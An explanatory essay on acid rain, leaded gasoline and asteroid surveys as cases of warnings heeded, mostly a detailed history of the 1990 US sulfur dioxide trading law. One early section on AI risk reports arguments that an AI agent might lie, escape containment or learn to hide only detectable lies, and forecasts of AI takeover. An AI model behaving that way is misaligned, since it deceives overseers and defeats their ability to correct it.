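# Acid Rain, Leaded Gasoline and Asteroid Surveys as Warnings Acted On, and What They Suggest About AI

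## What it means to act on a warning in time

Societies sometimes learn of a danger years before its worst effects arrive, and their responses vary widely. People who worry about new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), look to earlier warnings for some idea of what to expect. For example, governments acted on warnings about acid rain in the United States, lead in gasoline, and asteroids that could strike Earth.

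Acid rain forms when gases from burning fuel, chiefly sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, turn to acid in the air and fall with the rain, often far from where the fuel was burned. In 1990 the US Congress capped the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and divided that total into permits that the plants could buy and sell. Under this system, called cap-and-trade, emissions fell sharply.

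In the 1920s, fuel companies began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engine knock, the rattle of fuel burning at the wrong moment. Cars released the lead into the air people breathed, and lead damages the heart and the developing brain. Rich countries phased out leaded gasoline first, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

With asteroids, the disaster is in the future, if it comes at all. NASA funds telescopes that search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets that come within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. Once astronomers have tracked an object long enough, they can calculate its path decades ahead, which could leave time to deflect it.

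Not all of these cases are clear successes. The BBC's *Climate change* includes both acid rain and leaded petrol among environmental disasters that the world has "almost fixed". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, lists lead in petrol among its "false negatives", cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The two classify leaded petrol differently because the BBC article considers the eventual outcome and the agency's report considers how long it took, not because they disagree about the facts. The phrase "acted on in time" therefore needs a definition before anyone can apply it.

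### Warnings, delays and preventable harm

A warning is a public, reasoned claim by informed people that a specific harm will occur or grow unless someone acts. That condition distinguishes it from a forecast that a disaster is likely, which already includes a guess about how people will respond. When people heed a warning, no disaster follows, so in hindsight the warning resembles a false alarm.

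The response lag is the number of years between the first well-grounded warning and the first binding rule or funded program that addresses it. A timely response prevents most of the harm that was still preventable when the warning came. Whether a response is timely therefore depends on how fast the harm builds as well as on the length of the lag.

The second definition fits in a short formula. Let W be the harm that would have followed the warning if nobody had responded, A the harm that actually followed, and U the harm that even the fastest response could not have prevented. Then

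share prevented = (W − A) / (W − U)

and the response is timely if the share is above one half. Suppose a pollutant kills 1,000 people a year, would have stayed in use for another 40 years, and would take any government at least 5 years to remove. W is 40,000 deaths and U is 5,000. A ban that takes effect after 10 years saves 30,000 of the 35,000 people whom anyone could have saved, or 86 percent. A ban after 30 years saves 10,000, or 29 percent, and fails. But if the pollutant would otherwise have stayed in use for 100 years, the same 30-year ban saves 70,000 out of 95,000 and passes with 74 percent, although just as many people died waiting for it.

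Much therefore depends on W, what would have happened without the response. Historians have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. For asteroids, W is also an average over possible futures (the chance of an impact times the loss), because in most of those futures no large asteroid would hit.

Talk of acting in time conflates three different things. The first is foreseeing a harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early studies of global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The second is limiting a harm already under way. By the 1980s, the BBC reports, fish were disappearing from Scandinavian rivers and some North American lakes were almost lifeless, so a law on acid rain could only stop the damage from spreading. The third is acting only after a disaster. *Warning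 shots*, a 2026 blog post, cites the responses to Chernobyl and the September 11 attacks as examples of this pattern, which many people expect AI policy to follow.

One history can contain more than one of these. Scientists foresaw the thinning of the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible, was damage control. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after British researchers announced the hole over Antarctica. Of the three main cases, only the asteroid surveys address a catastrophe that has not begun.

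### Why the question matters for AI

Damage control comes too late for a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause one soon. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have about as much chance of success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

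Slower AI progress might seem much less dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogs 143 lines of reasoning from debates about existential risk. One is that without a sudden jump in capability, society has time to observe, debate and respond. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who similarly argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not continue with systems that keep failing.

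Carlsmith finds this too optimistic. He grants that there may be warning shots, limited harmful events that show a larger danger is real, such as an early AI agent lying to people or breaking out of a contained environment. But noticing a fault doesn't repair it, and a patch may only hide it. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch, so visible incidents could become rarer while the fault remains. Some developers may also go ahead despite knowing the danger, for profit or advantage, which puts pressure on the cautious ones to follow. He compares this to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote.

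Competition matters just as much in accounts without a dramatic takeover. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets, people do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In this scenario, some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, adds a mechanism that would weaken resistance over time: companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the governments and public opinion that might have restrained them. The paper answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it.

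The strength of this pressure is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a collective-action problem, in which each party behaves reasonably but the joint result is unsafe, though it allows that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Carlsmith also concedes this, giving the example of drug companies, which compete hard to be first without safety standards generally collapsing.

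Other writers think the pessimists overlook how people will respond to the risk. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) objected to what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He cited the burst of political activity in 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI and a safety summit in Britain, which came when AI had done little harm. He expected rules to tighten as systems grew visibly more capable, and gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removes one of Barnett's examples, though his forecast has eight years to run.

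Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the structure of the gradual scenarios, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The criticism is fair, but his alternative is also worrying, since he expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious social conflict. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI capability, to limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, there is more time to correct mistakes.

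Much of this disagreement is about whether parties that notice a danger will hold back when doing so hurts them more than their rivals. Barnett could be right that governments will pay attention, and Christiano could also be right that a state that slows down alone will lose ground. Past cases might help show whether attention leads to restraint under those conditions.

### The argument from precedent

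The hopeful reading of history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies have acted on some warnings early enough to prevent most of the harm.
2. Certain features of those cases explain why they acted. The usual candidates are that people could measure the danger, that prevention was affordable, and that few actors had to agree.
3. The risk from advanced AI shares those features.
4. So timely action on AI is likely.

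The pessimistic version keeps the first two premises and denies the third. On this view, timely action is unlikely because nobody can measure the danger of an AI takeover as a doctor measures lead in blood, restraint would mean giving up enormous profits, and many firms and states would have to agree to it. In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI just fine and answered "probably not", though he thought the question needed more investigation.

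For the optimistic version of the argument, the second premise must be that the three features are sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for action. The pessimistic version requires them to be necessary, so that action usually fails without them. Showing that AI lacks the features would defeat the optimistic version without establishing the pessimistic one, because governments might act for some other reason.

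*Warning shots* proposes such a reason. In the usual comparison cases, politicians could wait for a disaster because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better precedent, since governments understood their destructive potential before the first detonation. That precedent is awkward for an optimist, because governments responded by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament, but they never agreed on the details.

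### Why three successes are not enough

Even if all three cases were clear successes and had the listed features, the second premise would not follow. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars of economic development had studied a few fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments tightly controlled organized labor, and concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether stagnant countries also repressed labor.

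Geddes tested the theory by scoring developing countries on labor repression and comparing the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. A score of 1 meant that unions were free and strikes were legal and reasonably common. A score of 4 meant that the state banned or wholly controlled unions, or that violence against workers was severe. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth, which seemed to support the theory. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a comparison of two variables cannot do that. But nobody could have discovered its weakness by studying the five success stories more closely.

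People acted on the warnings about acid rain, leaded gasoline and asteroids, so these cases alone can't show what leads people to act. The danger may have been measurable in all three, but it may have been just as measurable in a dozen cases where nobody did anything.

Pessimists also select cases by outcome. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) pairs thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong with past cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. A catalog built that way will contain few dangers that people averted. The European Environment Agency looked for false alarms, cases where regulators took precautions that later proved unnecessary, and found them "few and far between". This is useful evidence against the fear of overreaction, but it does not show what share of sound warnings are ignored, because the agency chose its cases on the advice of editors and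 an advisory board, and most of them are cases of neglect.

The ideal remedy would be a sample of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Such a sample is hard to assemble, partly because a harm that never happened leaves little trace. An easier remedy is to find a contrast case, a risk that resembles one of the three in most respects but that people handled worse. If that risk also had the supposedly decisive feature, the feature was not sufficient, and the hopeful argument loses some support. Testing the pessimist's claim requires finding a warning that people heeded even though the feature was missing.

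Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions, which Geddes discusses, shows how it helps to compare cases with different outcomes. Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military threats from abroad. But Prussia and Japan faced threats at least as severe as France did and had no revolution, so foreign threats alone could not be the explanation. The dominant classes in Prussia and Japan lacked the independent economic base needed to block the state's reforms, and Skocpol made that difference part of her theory.

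Governments moved much faster on ozone depletion than on climate change, although both involve gases that spread through the whole atmosphere and scientists predicted the damage from both before they could detect it. Anna Jones, a polar scientist whom the BBC interviewed, points to the fact that industry had alternatives to the ozone-destroying chemicals, while fossil fuels had no such immediate replacement. This supports the idea that cheap prevention matters but cannot prove it, because the two problems also differ in the size of the industries involved and in how many people depend on their products.

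No two real cases differ in only one respect, and researchers can choose pairs that favor the conclusion they hope for. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to constructing their pairs after the fact. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different rules for choosing cases and found that some led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others. A contrast case is most convincing when it could have counted against the argument of the person who chose it.

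Lead was as poisonous in the 1920s, when companies began selling leaded gasoline, as it was half a century later, when governments began phasing it out. Something else must have changed in between to explain the change in policy.

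## How acid rain became the subject of a US law

By June 1983, a panel appointed by President Reagan's science adviser had enough evidence on acid rain to recommend cuts in sulfur emissions. Within months Congress had about two dozen acid rain bills pending, but it passed no controls until 1990. By then different people held power in Washington and the law would divide the cost differently, though the pollutant, as with lead, had not become more harmful.

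### Tall smokestacks and distant lakes

Acid rain contains sulfuric acid, which forms from sulfur dioxide, and nitric acid, which forms from nitrogen oxides. Burning coal releases both pollutants. The acids reach the ground in snow, fog and dry particles as well as in rain. Electric utilities emitted about 70 percent of US sulfur dioxide in 1985, nearly all of it from coal. The harm to a lake depends partly on the surrounding soil and rock, since some soils neutralize acid much better than others.

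The acid traveled far partly because of an earlier effort to clean the air. In 1948 a smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, the site of a zinc plant, killed 20 people. The disaster helped bring about the Clean Air Act of 1970, according to the Science History Institute's podcast episode *Whatever Happened to Acid Rain?* (2018). The act led to national limits on the concentration of sulfur dioxide in local air. A power company could meet these limits without removing any sulfur if it built a taller smokestack and let the wind dilute the gas. Utilities built more than 400 tall stacks, many of them over 500 feet high (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012), and the sulfur came down tens or hundreds of miles away. The stacks also tended to increase the total amount of acid, because gas that stays aloft longer has more time to react.

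Another side effect of the 1970 act was to give utilities a reason to keep old power plants running, because it set strict emission rates for new plants but left old ones to the states. In 1985, generating units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants still produced 83 percent of the sulfur dioxide from power plants.

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it restricted tall smokestacks and, in effect, required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. This protected miners of high-sulfur coal in Appalachia and the Midwest against competition from cleaner coal. Western states, which had low-sulfur coal and were building many new plants, bore much of the cost, and their senators still remembered this when Congress amended the act again in 1990.

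### From rain samples to a research program

In 1963 the ecologist Gene Likens and his colleagues began sampling rain at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire. The first samples were roughly 100 times more acidic than expected, and the team did not know why. A few years later Likens talked with Svante Odén on an overnight train from Stockholm to Oslo. Odén, a Swedish scientist, had found acid rain in Scandinavia and thought the pollution came from more industrialized parts of Europe. The conversation helped Likens make sense of his own data.

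His team still needed to know how acidic rain is without pollution, so they collected rain in places such as southern Chile and an island in the middle of the Indian Ocean. They estimated its natural pH at about 5.1. Each step down the pH scale means ten times as much acid. The team also used small airplanes to follow the plumes from Midwestern smokestacks.

Sweden presented a case study of sulfur pollution crossing borders to a United Nations conference in 1972. In 1974 Likens and Herbert Bormann published an article in *Science* that described acid rain as a serious problem across the northeastern United States and traced much of it to Midwestern smokestacks. The article turned the puzzle of the 1963 samples into a public warning, and *The New York Times* reported it on the front page.

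Coal companies and utilities responded with their own research. The historian Rachel Rothschild told the podcast's hosts that industry scientists hoped to find another cause, such as logging, and exaggerated the uncertainty when they could not. The hosts said that the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, offered $400,000 to anyone who could discredit Likens's work. In a 1980 television debate, a coal executive conceded that rain was acidic but not that it did any damage.

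Acid rain became a diplomatic problem at about the same time, and at first it was the United States that complained about Canada. In 1978 Congress called for talks with Canada, partly because of a coal plant planned in Ontario near a wilderness area in Minnesota. In June 1980 it passed the Acid Precipitation Act, which set up a ten-year research program, later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). That August the two governments signed a memorandum of intent to negotiate a treaty on air pollution, including cuts in emissions.

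### The delay of the 1980s

Canadian officials expected an agreement by about the beginning of 1982, but the talks broke down that year. Riordan, a scientist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who took part in the dispute, describes it from the American side in *Acid Deposition*. Both delegations agreed that sulfur from the air was the likely cause of long-term acidification in a number of lakes. They disagreed about what else the evidence showed.

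Researchers had found fewer than 180 lakes in the northeastern United States, and fewer than 100 in Canada, with an average pH below 5.0. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these to all the lakes in the region. The Americans objected that scientists had mostly studied known trouble spots, that nearby smelters had polluted some of the lakes, and that soils vary over short distances. The Canadians also proposed a target of 20 kilograms of sulfate per hectare per year, because they had seen no acid lakes below that level. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each of several levels.

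These were reasonable scientific objections, but they did not show that waiting was the right policy. If the safe level might be as low as 10 kilograms, for example, the Canadian target was arguably too lax. Riordan himself emphasizes that how much to spend on protecting lakes is a political question rather than a scientific one.

Other scientists had already reported damage. Four federal agencies sponsored the National Research Council's *Atmosphere-Biosphere Interactions* (1981), and Odén served on the committee that wrote it. A later National Academies report cites the 1981 report as evidence that air pollutants can harm ecosystems far from their sources. The Reagan administration did not accept that the science justified new controls. It wanted to do more research first and to see what a 27 percent fall in emissions between 1974 and 1980 would achieve. Opponents estimated that controls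 would cost up to $4 billion a year for as long as 20 years.

The administration's own reviewers then gave it much the same advice. Its science adviser, George Keyworth, had appointed a panel under William Nierenberg, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to review the joint work with Canada. Oran's *An Acid Reign*, a 1984 opinion piece in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes the panel's conclusion that "steps should be taken now" to reduce sulfur emissions, starting with the most cost-effective. The panel warned that by the time the science was definite, the damage might be irreversible. Five days later, the National Research Council reported that acid rain would decrease in proportion to any cut in sulfur dioxide emissions.

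The physicist Fred Singer was the only member of the Nierenberg panel whom the White House had appointed directly. He wrote a separate appendix suggesting that the data did not yet justify government action, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to the book by Oreskes and Conway. According to the guide, Singer also sent a letter to a House committee that made the panel look seriously divided, although the split was eight to one.

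William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, had promised a plan by August 1983, but a White House task force twice vetoed his proposals. The last would have cut emissions by 3.4 million tons at a cost of $1.5 to $2.5 billion. The budget director, David Stockman, mocked the cost as "$5000 a fish". Likens briefed Reagan and the cabinet that September, and the following January the administration announced that it would keep studying the problem. West Germany had prepared rules in 1983 to cut its emissions by a third by 1995, though damage to its own forests gave it another reason to act.

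Congress was also unable to act. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), attribute the stalemate to two Democrats in key positions. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a state with high emissions and a great deal of high-sulfur coal, led the Senate Democrats. John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee that any bill had to pass through. His main worry was that any change to the Clean Air Act would bring stricter limits on car exhaust.

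The cost of controlling acid rain would have fallen heavily on a few Midwestern states, while New England, New York and Canada would have received the benefits. Some bills proposed spreading the cost through a national tax on electricity, but Western and Northeastern states did not want to pay for cleaning up the Midwest.

### Research as delay and as groundwork

NAPAP's annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, and total spending reached about $600 million by the end of 1990. Critics saw this as an expensive way of doing nothing. Riordan, who managed part of the research, describes it as a deliberate bargain. Supporters of emission cuts agreed to more research on three conditions: opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered for policy, the program had to offer a reasonable prospect of major progress within five to ten years, and the government had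 to pay for it. Opponents assumed that widespread new damage was unlikely in that time.

Some of the work addressed objections that had contributed to the failure of the talks with Canada. From 1984, for instance, NAPAP surveyed a statistical sample of lakes and streams, so scientists no longer had to generalize from known trouble spots. In *Confronting Acid Rain*, Johnson treats the program as a model of cooperation between science and government, and the 1990 law as its legacy.

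Pielke and Betsill (1997) are much more critical in *Policy for science for policy*. The program was supposed to compare policy options as well as study nature, but a new director shifted its focus to natural science, and it disbanded the group responsible for the comparisons. The first assessment, due in 1985, appeared in 1987, and critics objected that its executive summary did not match its chapters. The summary stressed that no abrupt change in lakes, crops or forests was likely at then-current pollution levels. The program never produced the next two planned assessments, and its final one came too late for the debate over the 1990 law.

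They contrast this with the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger public health or welfare. When the agency stalled in the 1980s, an environmental group sued, and in the settlement the EPA agreed to take part in international work on the problem. Nobody brought a similar suit to make NAPAP do what its founding law required, so research could continue indefinitely without anyone having to make a decision.

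Joskow and Schmalensee conclude that NAPAP's work had "no visible effect" on the legislative debates of 1990. The way the administration chose its target supports this conclusion. Schmalensee and Stavins report that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different emission levels. The administration settled on cutting emissions by 10 million tons a year from 1980 levels, largely because costs were thought to rise steeply beyond that point and because the figure was big enough to satisfy environmentalists and fulfill a campaign pledge.

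Pielke and Betsill nevertheless think it misleading to call NAPAP irrelevant, because it influenced policy indirectly. The program made at least one concrete contribution by compiling unusually good emissions data for 1985, which Congress used to calculate how many permits each power plant would receive.

Political pressure on the science came from the EPA as well as from opponents of controls. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) describes how the EPA called a NAPAP researcher named Krug a scientist of "limited credibility" after he discussed his findings on acid rain and acidic lakes on *60 Minutes*. The agency later withdrew the accusation. The broadcast aired in December 1990, weeks after Bush signed the acid rain law that the EPA would have to carry out.

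How slow the American response looks also depends on whether NAPAP was groundwork or delay. The response came six years after Likens and Bormann's article if the research program counts as one, and sixteen years after it if the program was a substitute for a response.

### What changed by 1990

Canadian objections helped make acid rain a political issue in the late 1970s and kept it one through the 1980s, but they can't explain why Congress acted in 1990 and not in 1983.

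The change of leaders in Washington fits the timing better. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan in January 1989, had promised to be "the Environmental President". Rothschild credits Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, with pushing him to break with Reagan on the issue. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine, a persistent advocate of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. Dingell still chaired his committee, but he no longer had a sympathetic president and Senate leader to help him block a bill.

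Public support for environmental protection had also grown. By 1989, 80 percent of Americans agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvements must continue regardless of cost, up from 45 percent in 1981. The constituency for coal was shrinking, as average daily employment in Eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. In Rothschild's view, congressional hearings on global warming in the summer of 1988 also made acid rain look easy to solve by comparison.

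Bush, a Republican, also had a way to regulate that fitted his principles. He had called for using the marketplace to solve environmental problems, and during 1988 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, circulated a cap-and-trade plan for sulfur dioxide. His staff hoped that the group's support would protect the idea from other environmentalists, some of whom disliked selling rights to pollute.

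Trading also helped politically because the government could give away the permits, called allowances, and Congress could argue about who received them without changing the total emissions allowed. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions, and members of Congress expected the allowances together to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running.

The bill still came close to failing. Bush threatened to veto the Senate committee's version unless its cost came down, and Mitchell moved the negotiations into private meetings. Byrd then proposed adding generous aid for coal miners who lost their jobs. Bush had promised to veto the bill if it included this aid, and the proposal lost by one vote. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that a few conservative senators with no such miners in their states supported Byrd in the hope that a veto would kill the bill.

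### Who received the allowances

The law may have succeeded because Congress bought off the states with the most to lose. Joskow and Schmalensee tested this explanation and others against the actual allocation of emissions allowances. Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposal, and Joskow later advised the EPA on carrying out the law, so neither was a detached observer.

The core rule for the program's second phase, which began in 2000, was simple. Let F be the fuel that a generating unit burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987, in millions of British thermal units (a measure of heat), and let r be the pounds of sulfur dioxide it released per million units in 1985. Then

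allowances per year = F × min(r, 1.2) / 2,000

where dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. A unit with F = 50 million and r = 4 emitted 100,000 tons a year but would receive only 30,000 allowances. An equally large unit with r = 0.8 emitted 20,000 tons and would receive 20,000. The rule thus put nearly the whole burden on dirty plants.

Congress added about 30 special provisions to this core. One rewarded any state that had more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity and whose population had grown by more than 25 percent between 1980 and 1988, conditions that only Florida met. Another helped plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, in North Dakota, the home state of the Senate committee's chairman. But a "ratchet" clause scaled almost all the allocations down to a fixed total, so a favor to one state mostly reduced the other states' allocations and did little to weaken the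 limit on pollution.

Joskow and Schmalensee measured who gained by comparing the final allocation with the average of three plausible alternatives: the core rule alone, the core rule plus the law's basic adjustments for fuel type and age, and the allocation that would have minimized total cost if states could not trade with one another. The states that had fought hardest against acid rain controls did worst. West Virginia received about 94,000 fewer allowances a year than this benchmark, a loss of 18 percent, and Pennsylvania about 88,000 fewer. California and New York each gained around 60,000.

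They then tested whether political and economic factors could predict these gains and losses across 47 states and the District of Columbia. States with high emissions or many high-sulfur coal miners tended to do worse. States with electoral weight, such as large swing states, tended to do better, as did those whose representatives led the relevant House committee and subcommittees. Most other committee and leadership posts made no detectable difference. The best pairing of one measure of dirtiness with one of political influence accounted for only 40 percent of the variation. The measures also overlapped too much to tell which of them mattered.

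The dirtiest states did get some compensation in the first phase, from 1995 to 1999. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois received extra allowances, and Congress set aside another 3.5 million allowances to encourage plants to install scrubbers, which let them keep burning high-sulfur coal. Joskow and Schmalensee found weak evidence that some states had accepted fewer allowances later in return for more at the start.

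Their simulated votes help explain why the dirty states could not get a better deal. In the simulations, members of Congress supported whichever rule gave their state more allowances. A plan to cut every state's emissions by the same percentage, which would have been gentler on the Midwest, lost to the core rule by 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House because clean states outnumbered dirty ones. The dirty states could block the law while they controlled the right offices, but they had little to bargain with once a bill reached the floor.

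### The votes and the agreement with Canada

The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. In each chamber 87 percent of Republicans voted in favor, along with 91 percent of Democrats in the Senate and 96 percent in the House. A carbon trading bill two decades later got far less support. But the 1990 margins overstate the agreement on acid rain, because the bill also dealt with urban smog and toxic air pollutants, and neither chamber voted separately on the acid rain provisions. Bush signed the bill on November 15, 1990.

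Four months later, in March 1991, Bush and the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, signed the treaty Canada had sought, the Air Quality Agreement. The United States promised the sulfur dioxide cuts that its new law already required, and Canada accepted a permanent national limit on its own emissions. Canada had entered the talks in 1980 hoping that a treaty would bring about American cuts, but Congress had to order the cuts before there could be a treaty.

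## How the sulfur dioxide market worked and what it achieved

The 1990 law let power plant owners decide how to stay within the cap. An owner could install scrubbers, burn coal with less sulfur, run a dirty plant for fewer hours, or buy allowances from another owner with some to spare. Owners had to surrender enough allowances to cover the sulfur dioxide their plants released each year.

In the 1980s, the EPA had let oil refiners trade credits for lead in gasoline, but no country had used cap-and-trade against pollution on this scale. Some people doubted that a market in permits would work.

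### Two phases, monitors and a fine

Power plants emitted about 17.5 million of the roughly 26 million tons of sulfur dioxide the United States released in 1980, and they had to make almost all of the planned 10-million-ton cut.

Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units, nearly all of them east of the Mississippi River. These units received allowances under a formula based on 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units. Phase II began in 2000, using a similar formula with a stricter rate of 1.2 pounds, and extended the program to about 3,200 units, covering nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States. Its cap of 8.95 million tons a year was about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

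Every unit had to measure its emissions continuously, and an owner without enough allowances automatically owed $2,000 for each excess ton. Allowances sold for $66.05 in EPA's *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction*, far less than the penalty, so compliance was nearly 100 percent. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) describes a Harvard workshop where one participant recalled that he opposed the costly monitors at first but later came to think the program's legitimacy depended on them.

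Each year the EPA holds back 2.8 percent of the allowances and auctions them. According to its guide for bidders (EPA 2026), the auctions provide a public price and a place for new utilities to buy allowances, and anyone may bid, including environmental groups. Congress had worried that utilities might hoard their allowances, but by March 1998 unrelated companies had traded 20.3 million, compared with 1.3 million sold at auction.

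Owners could also save, or "bank," unused allowances for later years, but they could not borrow from future years. Utilities knew that Phase II would make allowances scarcer, so many cut emissions more than they had to in the 1990s. Emissions fell well below the Phase I limit, then stayed above the Phase II cap for several years as utilities used their saved allowances. In 2001, for example, power plants emitted 10.6 million tons. Because of banking, some cuts came earlier and people breathed cleaner air sooner.

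### A trade between two plants

Suppose two plants each emit 20,000 tons a year and each receive 15,000 allowances, so together they must cut 10,000 tons. The first plant can cut up to 8,000 tons at $200 a ton by switching to low-sulfur coal. The second must pay $600 for each ton it cuts.

If each plant cuts 5,000 tons, the first spends $1.0 million and the second $3.0 million, for a total of $4.0 million. If the first cuts 8,000 tons and the second 2,000, they spend $1.6 million and $1.2 million, for a total of $2.8 million. Either way, the two plants together still emit 30,000 tons.

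To reach the cheaper result, the second plant must buy 3,000 allowances from the first. Let p be the price of one. The first plant spends $200 to free up an allowance and sells it for p, so it gains p − 200. The second avoids a $600 cut and pays p, so it gains 600 − p. Both are better off at any price between $200 and $600. Their combined gain is

3,000 × (600 − 200) = $1.2 million

whatever the price, which only decides how they divide the gain. At a price of $300 the accounts look like this:

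| | First plant | Second plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equal cuts, without trading | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Cost of cuts with trading | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Payment for 3,000 allowances | −$0.9 million | +$0.9 million | 0 |
| Net cost with trading | $0.7 million | $2.1 million | $2.8 million |

No official needs to know which plant can cut more cheaply, because the owners have a reason to find out. The initial division of allowances doesn't affect the total cost. If Congress had given the first plant 1,000 more allowances and the second 1,000 fewer, the second would have bought 4,000, and both plants would have made the same cuts. Members of Congress could therefore bargain over allowances for their states without making the program more expensive.

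The example leaves out where the plants are. After the trade, the second plant emits 18,000 tons instead of 15,000. If that plant is upwind of a large city and the first is in open country, the trade saves money but exposes more people to pollution. Under the 1990 law, an allowance covered one ton of sulfur dioxide emitted anywhere in the country.

### How far emissions fell, and why it cost so little

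Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36 percent, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the Phase II cap in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010. The 1990 program does not account for all of the later decline, because utilities were also responding to a stricter rule the EPA issued in 2005.

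The cuts cost much less than the government and industry had forecast. In 1990 the EPA estimated that the program would cost $6.1 billion a year by 2010. In 1998 an industry research institute put the figure at $1.7 billion and an independent think tank, Resources for the Future, at $1.1 billion. Schmalensee and Stavins give a range of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. They also report that the program cost 15 to 90 percent less than rules telling utilities how to cut emissions would have. Estimates of the savings vary widely because researchers compared the program with different hypothetical rules in different years.

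The EPA's forecast of $6.1 billion had already assumed that utilities would trade, so trading does not account for the whole difference between the forecast and the actual cost.

A better explanation is that shipping coal by rail became cheaper. The coal that is lowest in sulfur and cheapest to mine in the United States comes from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, a long way from most coal-fired plants. Until 1976 a federal commission set the rates for shipping it. Two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts, and by 1993 the average cost of shipping this coal to Midwestern power plants had fallen by more than half. Utilities also found inexpensive ways to adapt boilers designed for other kinds of coal. Some plants would have saved money by switching to Powder River coal even without a law on acid rain, and emissions from the units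 in the program were already falling between 1985 and 1993.

Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that about a third of the emission cuts in the program's early years came from railroad deregulation and the other two thirds from the program itself. Just over half of the Phase I units complied mainly by switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it in, and they made 59 percent of the cuts. Only about 10 percent installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28 percent of the cuts.

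Cheap western coal would also have lowered the cost of a conventional regulation, if the regulation had let utilities use it. If Congress had extended the 1977 scrubber requirement from new plants to old ones, utilities would have had much less to gain from cleaner coal. Part of the program's advantage therefore came from letting owners choose how to cut emissions, and a simple limit on each plant's emission rate would also have allowed that choice.

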